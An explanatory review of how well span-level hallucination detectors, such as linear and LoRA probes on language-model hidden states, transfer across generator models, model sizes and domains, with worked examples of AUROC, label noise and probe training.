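# How well span-level hallucination detectors transfer across models, model sizes and domains

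## What a span-level detector does and what it means for one to transfer

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A hallucination is text that reads well but is false or unsupported by the material the model was given, and a hallucination detector estimates where it occurs. Many detectors give one score to a whole answer. A span-level detector scores parts of the answer separately, so it can flag the birthplace in a sentence without flagging the birth date.

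Building a detector requires labelled text, which takes a lot of work to produce because a person or a model with a search engine has to check each name and date. A detector built with one language model transfers if it also works on text from a different or larger model, or on a subject absent from its training data. This would save much of the labelling work. Researchers have tested for transfer with several rather different experiments, which often go by the same name.

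### Spans and token labels

A span is a stretch of consecutive tokens, such as a name, a date or a phrase, that gets one label. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives this example from a biography: "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." The date is right and the birthplace is wrong, so they get opposite labels. Small words such as "he" and "on" count as correct.

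Hallucinated spans tend to be short. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 answers that six language models wrote from supplied documents, in which annotators marked the unsupported spans. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), the median span in that collection is 5 tokens long, about a tenth of the spans are a single token, and 9 percent are longer than 20.

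Most span-level detectors work token by token, so researchers have to convert span labels into token labels, which they do in different ways. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, give every token in an entity that entity's label and treat all other tokens as correct. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, asked three annotators to mark the smallest stretch of text that would have to change, and counted a token as hallucinated when at least two included it. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, use one label for the token that opens a hallucinated span, another for the tokens that continue it and a third for everything else, so their detector has to find exactly where an error starts.

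The choice matters for transfer because a new dataset may use a different labelling rule. If one dataset's annotators mark "born in 2002" and another's mark only "2002", a detector fitted to the first can score lower on the second even if it finds every error.

### Two meanings of "hallucinated"

A detector can look for text that is wrong about the world or text that a supplied document doesn't support. Obeso and colleagues look for the first kind, such as made-up names, dates and citations in answers to general questions. The second kind is judged only against the document. In an example from Niu and colleagues, the supplied passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for a 3D ultrasound and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer gave weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures, and the annotators marked that phrase as a conflict with the source.

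A statement can be true and still lack support. CH-Wang and colleagues imagine a summary of a story in which a man buys a Nubian goat. The summary adds that the Nubian is a British domestic breed, which is correct but counts as a hallucination because it isn't in the story. Niu and colleagues follow the same rule, but they also mark unsupported statements that may be true, so that users of the data can leave them out.

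A detector of factual errors and a detector of unsupported text can therefore disagree about a sentence and both be right by their own labels. They may also need different information from the language model. Monea and colleagues, cited by CH-Wang and colleagues, found that language models use separate processes to recall facts and to use supplied text. A detector that works for one kind of error may not work for the other, even on text from the same model.

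### How a linear probe reads a hidden state

A language model is a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called the token's hidden state. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses models whose hidden states have between 2,048 and 5,120 entries. A hidden state depends on the token and everything before it, so it can carry information about whether the token fits its context.

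A linear probe is a logistic regression on that vector:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the token is wrong. Training adjusts w and b to make p high on tokens labeled "hallucinated" and low on the rest. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0, then w·h + b = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82.

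Obeso and colleagues also train LoRA probes, for which they add small weight matrices to the language model and train them together with w and b. This changes the hidden states to suit the detector, whereas a plain linear probe leaves the language model unchanged.

Any language model can process a finished text and produce a hidden state for each token, so h in the formula can come from a model other than the one that wrote the text. The model that wrote the text is called the generator, and a separate model whose hidden states the detector uses is called an observer. When the detector uses the generator's own hidden states, this is called self-detection.

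### From token scores to a figure for the detector

The probe gives one score per token, so the token scores must be combined to score a span. Obeso and colleagues use the highest token score in the span, called the span-max score, because marked spans are often longer than the error. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong. If the four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 but the average is only 0.33, which hides the one high score. They apply the same idea in training, where the loss covers every token at first and gradually shifts to only the highest-scoring token of each entity.

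Yeh and colleagues average the token scores instead. Averaging reduces the effect of a single stray high score, which is more likely in a long span because it has more tokens. The rule for combining scores is part of the detector, so two papers that use different rules are not measuring quite the same thing.

A detector's span scores are usually summarized by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated span scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Suppose a text contains two hallucinated spans with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two supported spans with scores 0.6 and 0.1. The hallucinated span scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

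AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a user of the detector has to choose one. Recall is the share of hallucinated entities that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of supported entities that it flags. At a threshold of 0.7, the toy detector flags one of the two hallucinated entities and no supported ones. At 0.3 it flags both hallucinated entities, but its false positive rate is 50 percent. Papers report recall at a fixed false positive rate. The best probe that Obeso and colleagues tested on long general-knowledge answers was a LoRA probe on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.3-70B. It had an AUROC of 0.90 and a recall of 0.72 at a false positive rate of 10 percent.

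Even with those figures, if 150 of 1,000 entities were wrong, the detector would catch 108 of them and also flag 85 of the 850 correct ones, so 44 percent of its alarms would be false.

This gap widens as errors become rarer. In one of Gupta and Buscaldi's test sets, 2.4 percent of tokens open a hallucinated span. A simple neural classifier on hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.90, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of its alarms are correct as it catches more errors, was 0.33. Random guessing would give 0.024, so the detector found a real signal, but a reader who saw only the AUROC would expect far fewer false alarms. The same caution applies when comparing AUROCs across datasets with different error rates.

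### Three operations that go by the name "cross-model"

Given two language models, A and B, and a probe first trained on A, researchers have changed three different things and called each change cross-model transfer.

| Operation | Hidden states in training | Text in training | Hidden states in use | Text in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading another model's text | A | A | A | B |
| Training on another model's text | A | B | A | A |
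| Moving the probe's weights | A | A | B | B |

In reading, model A processes text that model B wrote, and the probe still gets the kind of vector it was fitted to. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models and found that a probe's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Training on another model's text matters mainly because it could reduce costs, since one labelled collection could then be used to train many detectors. The same group fitted a probe on Mistral-Small-24B with text from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of the AUROC of a probe fitted on Mistral's own text.

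Moving the trained weights themselves to another model means applying w and b to hidden states from a network that was not used to fit them. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural classifier on one model's raw hidden states and applied it to another's. Across five pairs of models, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about chance.

That comparison is not controlled, because Deng and colleagues score whole answers and used other models and data. But the split is to be expected, because each network arranges its hidden states in its own way. If B's hidden state were the toy vector from above with its entries swapped, (−1, 2), the same weights would give a sum of 0 and a probability of 0.5, even though no information was lost. The two vectors may also differ in length. Rathmayr and colleagues, whose single probe judges text from six generators, expect a probe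 fitted on one observer to fail on another, but they did not test this.

Even if models A and B arranged their hidden states alike, so that a probe trained on A gave the same predictions on B, the probe could still miss a third model's mistakes whether it read A's hidden states or B's. Similarly, an observer's hidden states may contain enough information to catch a weak model's crude errors, but a probe trained only on those errors may miss the subtler ones in the observer's own text.

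Many experiments mix the operations. Gupta and Buscaldi fit a new classifier for each observer, using labelled text from the same generator whose output it will classify. A good result shows that the observer's hidden states contain the signal, but not how well the detector would work on a generator whose text it was not trained on.

### Size and domain

A change in model size may affect detection in two ways. A larger observer may know more facts, and a larger generator may make errors that are harder to spot. An experiment that replaces a small model with a large one in both roles can't separate these effects.

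CH-Wang and colleagues varied only the observer. They took answers that the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had written from supplied material, ran them through the 7- and 70-billion versions, and fitted new probes on each. They found no significant difference in detection. Yeh and colleagues ran a similar test by passing biographies through 17 models, none of which had written them. They used scores computed from token probabilities, which need no training, and the choice of score mattered more than the model's size or family.

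The other is domain, meaning the subject or the task. A held-out domain is one that is absent from the detector's training data. A probe that CH-Wang and colleagues fitted on one of three tasks (news summaries, replies in a conversation, restaurant descriptions) generalised poorly to the others. The origin of the errors also mattered. Their answer-level probe for news summaries had an F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.75 on errors that a language model had made by itself, but only 0.17 on errors that people had written into reference summaries. Different annotation instructions may explain part of that drop. The signal was present in all three sizes of Llama 2 but did not carry from one task to the next, so agreement across models is weak evidence that a detector will transfer across domains.

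### Whole answers and single spans

Much of the published evidence on transfer concerns answer-level detectors, and it may not apply to span-level detection. The clearest example is in *MedHal-Loc* (2026), a benchmark for medical text. One detector there had the second-best mean F1 over five datasets at deciding whether an answer contained an error, but it located errors no better than chance.

A detector can raise its answer-level score by using cues that don't locate the error. On the test data of Rathmayr and colleagues, answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.66. A detector that relies on such a cue may keep its score on a new model's text as long as the cue holds, but we couldn't tell from that score whether it can find a wrong date.

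Going from tokens to answers is easier. *CORTEX* (2026) gives each answer the highest score among its tokens and is competitive with detectors trained at the answer level. Some of those detectors still did well enough to suggest that judging an answer also takes information that no single token contains. Detection on short answers also transfers only partly to long texts. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on single-entity trivia answers stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind on long texts, however much trivia they added.

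Span-level scores also differ in what they require of the detector. Obeso and colleagues give the detector a list of marked entities to score, so it never has to find where an error begins or ends. In *ToolHACE* (2026), the detector must propose the span itself, and a proposal counts only if its overlap with the marked span is more than 75 percent of the two combined. If the marked span has four words, a five-word proposal that contains it passes and a six-word one fails. The benchmark *SHAM-Bench* (2026) attributes many apparent misses to such disagreements over boundaries. Human annotators also find spans harder to agree on, and those of Niu and colleagues agreed on 91.8 percent of answers but only 78.8 percent of spans. A modest drop in a strict span score on a new dataset may therefore come from boundary disagreements, even if the detector still finds the same errors.

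## Entity probes tested on the text of five open models

Disagreements over where a span starts and ends hardly affect the five-model experiment by Obeso and colleagues, because their probes score entities that an annotator has already marked. Their figures below are span-level unless stated otherwise.

### How the entities got their labels

The researchers started from LongFact, a public set of 2,280 prompts for long factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, which they call LongFact++. Most of the new prompts are questions about 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, with 20 questions per topic. The rest ask for biographies of well-known people, research summaries with references, or the facts behind landmark American court cases. Models often refused to answer questions about less famous cases, and a refusal contains almost nothing to label. Every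 prompt ended with a request for as many names, numbers and dates as possible.

Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, then extracted each name, date, quantity and citation from the answers, searched the web for evidence, and labelled the entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues count the last two as hallucinated. They instructed the model to ignore small technicalities, but to be sceptical of obscure claims and to choose "insufficient information" when it couldn't confirm one. A "hallucinated" entity is therefore one that Claude Sonnet 4 could not confirm, and some of these will be true.

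The marked spans have a median length of 5 tokens, and one in ten is longer than about 13. The long ones are often claims about real things, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy exists, but the election may not have happened, so the annotator marks the whole phrase. The annotator occasionally quoted text that wasn't in the answer, and the researchers discarded any span that did not match the answer word for word.

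Labelling one answer cost about $0.70. The long answers used for training numbered 22,000 across the five models, which comes to roughly $15,000.

### How accurate the labels are

One person checked 50 spans by searching the web, without seeing the annotator's labels, and agreed with 84 percent of the labels. With 50 spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71 to 92 percent. This check also can't reveal errors the annotator didn't mark.

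To test the annotator, the researchers had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages as conversation and insert wrong dates, wrong figures and misattributed quotes at known places. Across 100 passages with 904 planted errors, the annotator caught 729, or 80.6 percent. It gave the right label to every span it marked that contained a planted error, so it must have missed the other 175 by not marking them. Among the unaltered entities it marked, it labeled 15.8 percent as errors.

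An error that the annotator never marked is left out of the evaluation, because only marked entities are scored, but a correct entity labeled "hallucinated" stays in and lowers the score of a good detector.

The second effect could be large. Suppose 1,000 marked entities include 300 real errors, and the annotator also flags 15.8 percent of the 700 correct ones, about 111. Then 27 percent of the entities labelled hallucinated are actually correct. A perfect fact-checker would score these the same as other correct entities, so it would rank them above entities labelled correct only half the time, and its AUROC would be about 0.865.

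The best probe, the LoRA probe on Llama-3.3-70B, did better, reaching 0.93 on the LongFact++ prompts. A perfect fact-checker would reach 0.93 under this much label noise only if nearly half of all marked entities were real errors. If the share is lower, either the annotator wrongly flags fewer entities in ordinary model text than it did in the audit, or the probe has learned to predict some of those mistakes. The first would be a little surprising, since Obeso and colleagues expect facts from Wikipedia to be easier to verify than typical model output. The second is quite possible, because the annotator's instructions push it to flag obscure details, and a language model can probably recognize when a detail is obscure.

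The researchers also had Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, label 224 of the test answers. The probes scored about 0.01 higher against its labels than against those of Claude Sonnet 4, so they probably had not merely fitted Sonnet's quirks. However, the two Claude models may well tend to flag the same things.

### The loss and the LoRA probe

The training loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

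The first sum runs over all tokens i and the second over the marked entities s. The label y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and p is the probe's probability. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln(p) if y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if y is 0, so it is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. Ordinary tokens greatly outnumber entity tokens, so the weight w is 10 inside a marked entity and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1.

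In the earlier example, the hallucinated span "born in 2002" has token scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first sum is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32. Most of this penalty comes from the low scores for "born" and "in", although nothing is wrong with those words. The second sum uses only the highest score and is 0.11. The first sum is still useful early in training because it gives the probe a signal from every token.

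Once ω reaches 1, only marked entities affect the loss. The evaluation also scores only marked entities, so the cross-model figures don't measure how often a probe would raise false alarms in the rest of a text.

The probe uses the hidden state at about 95 percent of the model's depth, which is layer 30 in a model with 32 layers. A LoRA probe also adds matrices to the layers before that point. Each added matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few trainable numbers. With a rank (the thin dimension) of 16, it has 131,072, compared with 16.8 million numbers in an original matrix of 4,096 by 4,096.

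The added matrices also change what the model writes. In most of the experiments, Obeso and colleagues added only a weak penalty against such changes. With that setting, GPT-4.1, as judge, gave the adapted Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of only 34 percent against the original model, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. A different and stronger penalty raised the rate to 53 percent and lowered AUROC by only 0.004. An observer model doesn't need the penalty because it writes nothing, but the text then has to go through a second model, which takes more compute than scoring tokens as the generator produces them.

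### Twenty-five pairs of observer and generator

The five models are Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, Gemma-2-9B from Google, Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba, and Mistral-Small-24B from Mistral. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers trained a LoRA probe for each model on that model's own labelled answers, then ran every probe on the test answers of all five. This gives five results for self-detection and twenty in which the probe's model processes text that another model wrote. All five models answered the same 2,000 test prompts, half from LongFact and half from LongFact++. None of these prompts appeared in the training data.

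The typical cross-model gap of 0.02 to 0.04 is small. Self-detection scores were near 0.9, so a detector that loses 0.04 still keeps about nine tenths of its advantage over guessing.

The paper gives exact self-detection figures for both kinds of probe:

| Model | Linear, LongFact | LoRA, LongFact | Linear, LongFact++ | LoRA, LongFact++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.868 | 0.904 |
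| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.894 | 0.927 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.820 | 0.873 | 0.839 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.838 | 0.895 | 0.847 | 0.896 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.889 |

The Llama rows are not quite comparable with the others. Obeso and colleagues trained the Llama probes on about 25,000 samples from all five models, whereas each of the other three probes was trained on 2,000 answers from its own model. The Llama rows also can't replace the self-detection figures from the cross-model test, because each probe in that test was limited to its own model's text.

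On LongFact, the LoRA probes score 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the linear probes, which is more than the typical loss from reading another model's text. The researchers ran the cross-model test only with LoRA probes, so a linear probe might lose more or less than 0.04 on another model's text.

The "within 0.02 to 0.04" figure is also not necessarily a penalty for reading another model's text, because an outside model's probe can score higher than the model's own. In the label audit, the probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.933 on the 224 answers by Llama-3.1-8B, while the 8B model's own probe scored 0.910. Someone checking the output of Llama-3.1-8B would do better with the larger model's probe, if cost doesn't matter. However, these may be the probes trained on text from all five models, in which case the 70B probe had already seen labelled answers by the 8B model.

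### Larger observers and larger generators

Probes on larger models scored higher on every generator's text, and every probe scored higher on text from smaller generators. Obeso and colleagues attribute the second pattern to limits in what the probed model has learned. If Llama-3.3-70B correctly gives an obscure date that Qwen-2.5-7B never learned, the Qwen probe cannot recognise the date as correct and may flag it.

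They add a caveat to the first pattern, which is that a larger model gets more adapter parameters under identical LoRA settings, and this may explain part of its advantage. Llama-3.3-70B's adapters have about five times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B's, because its layers are twice as wide and it has two and a half times as many of them.

The amount of training data also varied. The two Llama models had 8,000 long answers of their own each and the other three models had 2,000 each, so the largest observer also had four times as much labelled text as three of the other four.

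The linear probes in the table partly test whether adapters explain the larger model's advantage, because they use no adapters and the two Llama probes were trained on the same data. The 70B model's probe scored higher than the smaller model's, by 0.013 on LongFact and 0.026 on LongFact++, even though each probe was scoring its own model's text and the larger model's text is supposed to be harder. So the adapters are unlikely to account for the whole advantage.

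A later experiment removes more of these confounds, though it scores whole answers. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) had Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 12B answer questions from TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions. Training left the observers' weights fixed and adjusted only the probe and a few extra vectors that go into the observer's input alongside the text. With five such vectors and hidden states of 4,096 entries, the detector has 24,577 trainable parameters. The training split had 10,000 questions, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, so no language model decided the labels.

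The largest observer, Qwen3 32B, was usually the best detector for a given generator, and the small observers lost the most on answers from stronger models. Both findings agree with those of Obeso and colleagues. Mrykhin and Malykh also found that each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, which they attribute to patterns specific to each model. In the five-model test, however, every detector did best on the smaller models' text. The advantage on a detector's own model may be stronger in short trivia answers than in long ones, or the adapters may have hidden it in the five-model test. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

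In self-detection, where the observer and generator increase in size together, the two effects may cancel out. Plain linear probes on TriviaQA scored 0.766, 0.762 and 0.755 from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest.

Observer size mattered much less in another setting. Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, ran finished text through seven open models and trained classifiers on 18 measurements of each model's internal activity. The largest model was eighteen times the size of the smallest, but the classifiers' AUROCs spanned only 0.023, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama beat an 8-billion one on RAGTruth. These scores are for whole samples, not spans. Some of the measurements track how strongly the observer attends to a source document, which RAGTruth supplies with each answer, so the observer can compare the answer with the document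 without having learned the facts in training. That would also explain why CH-Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between three sizes of Llama 2 on document-based text.

Labeling errors are a possible explanation for the generator effect that doesn't involve the observer's knowledge. Larger models probably make fewer errors on these prompts. Suppose the 1,000 entities in the earlier calculation include 150 real errors instead of 300, and the annotator still flags 15.8 percent of the correct ones. Nearly half of the "hallucinated" labels would then be wrong, and a perfect fact-checker's AUROC would fall from about 0.865 to 0.76. The real effect must be smaller, given how well the probes scored, but it is in the same direction as the pattern Obeso and colleagues observed. They could test for it by having people check a sample of each generator's labels.

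### Training on another model's answers

The Mistral-Small-24B probe performed about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as on Mistral's own. Labeling costs $0.70 an answer, so reusing existing labels would save about $1,400 for each new model that needs 2,000 labeled answers.

The result covers one observer and one alternative source of text, which was the smaller model. The labelled set for Llama-3.1-8B was also four times as large as the one for Mistral. If the researchers used all of it, the extra data may have made up for a small loss from the mismatch.

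They released their annotations, which Liang and Wang (2025) used in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* to train probes on a frozen Qwen-2.5-7B. Their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.902 on that model's LongFact answers, compared with 0.838 for the linear probe and 0.895 for the LoRA probe in the table above. Replacing their linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC to 0.953.

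That would mean a frozen observer can match an adapted one, but the numbers look doubtful. In their results, AUROC and accuracy are identical to four decimal places for both probes. These are different measures that would almost never match so closely, so at least one column is probably wrong. Recall at a 10 percent false positive rate, listed separately, was 0.69 for their linear probe. Obeso and colleagues got 0.54 with a linear probe and 0.66 with adapters. If the recall column is correct, adapters may matter less than the five-model experiment suggests.

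Liang and Wang also tested their probes on medical and trivia answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but both the subject and the generator changed in those tests, so the results can't isolate the effect of a new generator.

### Are the signals independent of the model?

Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly capture features of factuality that don't depend on the model. The results support the part about model independence well. Whatever the probes respond to occurs in the text of all five models, and a model from another family can detect it. Gupta and Buscaldi's test also supports this part, since outside models found the start of a hallucinated span at least as well as the generator did.

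It is less certain that the probes respond to factuality. All five models answered the same test prompts with the same request for detail, Claude Sonnet 4 produced all the labels, and the adapters let each observer adjust to whatever predicts those labels. A probe that had learned to detect details too obscure to confirm would transfer between models just as well.

The split between training and test data might help such a probe. The researchers removed the test prompts from the training pool but describe no step that keeps whole topics apart, so a question about herpesviruses could be in the test set while others on the same topic are in the training set. The trivia data has a similar gap. The researchers kept each model's training and test questions separate, but they trained the main Llama probes on several models' answers, so a probe may have been trained on another model's answer to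 one of its test questions. That could inflate the trivia scores, but not the cross-model results, which use only the shared long-form prompts.

Several of their other experiments count against simpler explanations of the probes' performance. The AUROC on answers by Llama-3.1-8B was similar for dates, people, organisations and other entity types, so the probes aren't merely separating risky types, such as citations, from safe ones. They also aren't only detecting improbable words, since scores based on the generator's own token probabilities reached 0.71 to 0.76 on LongFact, well below the probes.

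In the most informative of these tests, the Llama models were asked directly whether a given sentence in their own answer contained a hallucination. Their AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training adapters to make their "yes" or "no" answers more accurate brought only marginal gains. If the wording alone were enough to predict the labels, the models should have learned to do so in training, because they see the same wording. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that a better training setup might have done better, so this is at most moderate evidence that the wording alone is not enough.

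Obscurity is harder to rule out. The best evidence against it is that the same probes also picked out wrong solutions to mathematics problems, whose labels don't come from web searches. The paper doesn't compare true and false details that are equally obscure, which would be a more direct test.

Even if the probes do respond to factuality, "independent of the model" can only refer to the model that generated the text. Each of the five observer models needed its own probe and adapters, and the experiment never moved a trained probe from one observer to another. When Deng and colleagues' answer-level detectors were moved between models, they fell to near chance.

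## One observer model judging six generators

In the five-model experiment, each observer model's probe was trained on that model's own answers, and a language model supplied the labels. In October 2026, Rathmayr and colleagues applied a single probe to answers from six generators, with labels from human annotators. Their detector, the Grounding Probe, gives each answer one score, so the figures in this section are answer-level unless stated otherwise. It tests for text that a supplied document doesn't support, whereas Obeso and colleagues' probes test for claims that are factually wrong.

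### Six models, one set of documents

The answers and labels come from RAGTruth, which Niu and colleagues built from 2,965 inputs for three tasks. In question answering, the model gets a question about daily life and three retrieved passages. In data-to-text writing, it describes a restaurant or bar from a structured record and a few customer reviews. In summarization, it gets a news article.

Six models from 2023 each wrote one answer to every input: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B, and the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Together they wrote 17,790 answers. All six worked from the same documents, so harder documents can't be the reason a detector does worse on one generator than on another.

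Two annotators marked the unsupported spans in every answer, and a third reviewed the answer if they differed considerably. Some of the marks depend on conventions. For example, some models treated an empty field in the business records as a "no", and the annotators counted that as a hallucination because a real "no" appears explicitly in the records. A probe fitted to these labels may learn such conventions, which another dataset may not share.

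An answer is flawed if it contains at least one marked span. About 69 percent of the business descriptions are flawed, compared with about 30 percent of the summaries and of the answers to questions. A detector can therefore score well just by recognizing business descriptions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC on the answers by Llama-2-7B was 0.712. ReDeEP, a published detector that uses the generator's internal activity, got 0.733 on the same answers, but 0.395 within the business descriptions, which is worse than guessing.

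A detector can easily identify the task. The business records are in JSON, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's hidden states perfectly separated the task that uses them from the others.

### How the Grounding Probe works

The observer processes the source passages, the question and the finished answer, in that order, in a single pass and generates no text. Rathmayr and colleagues take the hidden states from one layer near the middle of the network and average those of the answer's tokens. If an answer had three tokens with hidden states (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, −4), the average would be (2, −1). With the weights from the earlier toy example, the probability of a hallucination would again be 0.82.

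Before the logistic regression, they rescale each entry of the averaged vector and then reduce it to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training examples vary most. The reduction helps because they have only 15,090 training answers. Without it, the probe on their largest observer had 5,120 weights and an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training answers, but only 0.801 on the test answers. With it, the test AUROC was 0.894. A stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well, so the improvement comes from limiting how closely the probe can fit its training data.

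The training label is 1 if an answer contains any marked span and 0 otherwise, so the probe gets no information about where the errors are. Averaging also makes it unsuitable for locating them, because a typical marked span of 5 tokens contributes less than 5 percent of the average over an answer of more than 100 tokens. The fact that the average still works suggests that an error also affects the hidden states of later tokens, or that flawed answers differ from correct ones throughout. In cross-validation, averaging beat using only the second-last token of the answer by 0.10 to 0.12 AUROC.

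On this data, finding the unsupported spans is much harder than deciding whether an answer contains any. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B to write out the spans, and its F1 was 0.787 at the answer level but 0.527 at the character level. A good answer-level score from the Grounding Probe is therefore weak evidence of how well a span-level detector on the same hidden states would do.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested four observers on 2,700 answers that were not in the training data:

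| Observer | AUROC, probe alone |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 |

The largest observer has almost five times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only 0.015 higher. Singh and Paudel also found small differences between their seven observers on the same collection.

The researchers also asked each observer directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used its probability of answering "yes" as the score. The AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, and every observer scored at least 0.166 below its own probe. They used one untuned prompt, so a better prompt would probably narrow the gap. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC of 0.418 is below chance, which looks more like the result of a bad prompt for that model than a sign that it can't do the task.

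They then combined the probe with LettuceDetect, a smaller classifier that labels tokens as unsupported from the text alone. The combined score is 0.45 times the highest token score from LettuceDetect plus 0.55 times the probe's score. LettuceDetect alone had an AUROC of 0.864, and the combination with the 14B observer reached 0.924. They chose the weights using the test answers, which is usually bad practice, but equal weights did almost as well (0.9236). The two detectors seem to catch different errors. The probe did better on summaries (0.838 against 0.746), while LettuceDetect did slightly better on business descriptions.

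The combined figure is still answer-level. Any information about where the error is comes from LettuceDetect.

### Results for each generator

The table gives the test results with the 14B observer. Each generator contributed 450 answers.

| Generator | Flawed answers | LettuceDetect | Grounding Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
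| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Average of the six | 34.9% | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| All answers pooled | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |

The pooled AUROC is higher than the average of the six generators' AUROCs, by 0.028 for the combined detector, because the generators have such different error rates. A detector that only identified which model wrote an answer and used that model's error rate as the score would give every GPT-4 answer 0.093 and every Mistral answer 0.558. Its AUROC within any one generator would be 0.5, because all the scores would be equal. With the error rates in the table, its pooled AUROC would be about 0.72, because flawed answers come mostly from the models with high error rates and so usually get higher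 scores than correct ones.

The average of the six is the fairer figure for checking one particular model, but differences between tasks inflate it too. In the whole collection, GPT-4's flawed answers are 290 business descriptions, 74 summaries and 48 answers to questions. A detector that used only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on GPT-4's answers, which makes the probe's 0.811 less impressive.

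Averaging over the three tasks instead gives 0.859 for the probe, but each task still pools all six generators. Rathmayr and colleagues don't report results by generator and task together. Each of these groups would have 150 answers, and GPT-4 would have so few flawed answers to questions (perhaps seven) that the figure would be nearly meaningless. Still, recognising the task can't explain the probe's AUROC within a single task, which was 0.858 to 0.870 on answers to questions, depending on the observer, and 0.861 to 0.880 on business descriptions.

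The scores for the two OpenAI models are lower, but the reason is unclear. Their errors may be subtler. Annotator mistakes may also matter more, since a few correct answers wrongly marked as flawed make up a larger share of the flawed set when that set is small. GPT-4 has only 42 flawed answers in the test set, and the 95 percent interval for the combined detector runs from 0.807 to 0.930.

Singh and Paudel also published an AUROC for each of these generators, ranging from 0.801 to 0.849. However, their processed data did not record which model wrote each answer, so they divided the answers into artificial groups of 377. The AUROCs therefore don't show that their detector works equally well on all six generators. Rathmayr and colleagues used the order of the answers to work out which model wrote each one, and checked that the label and the task matched for all 2,700.

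### Leaving a generator out of training

The training answers came from the same six generators as the test answers. The probe might have learned that text in GPT-4's style is right more often than text in Mistral's style, which would not help with a seventh model. To check, the researchers refitted the probe six times, each time leaving out one generator's answers and testing the probe on them.

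They compared each refitted probe with one whose training set was the same size but included the left-out generator's answers. On average across generators, leaving one out raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.004, depending on the observer. For individual generators, the change ranged from −0.012 to +0.027.

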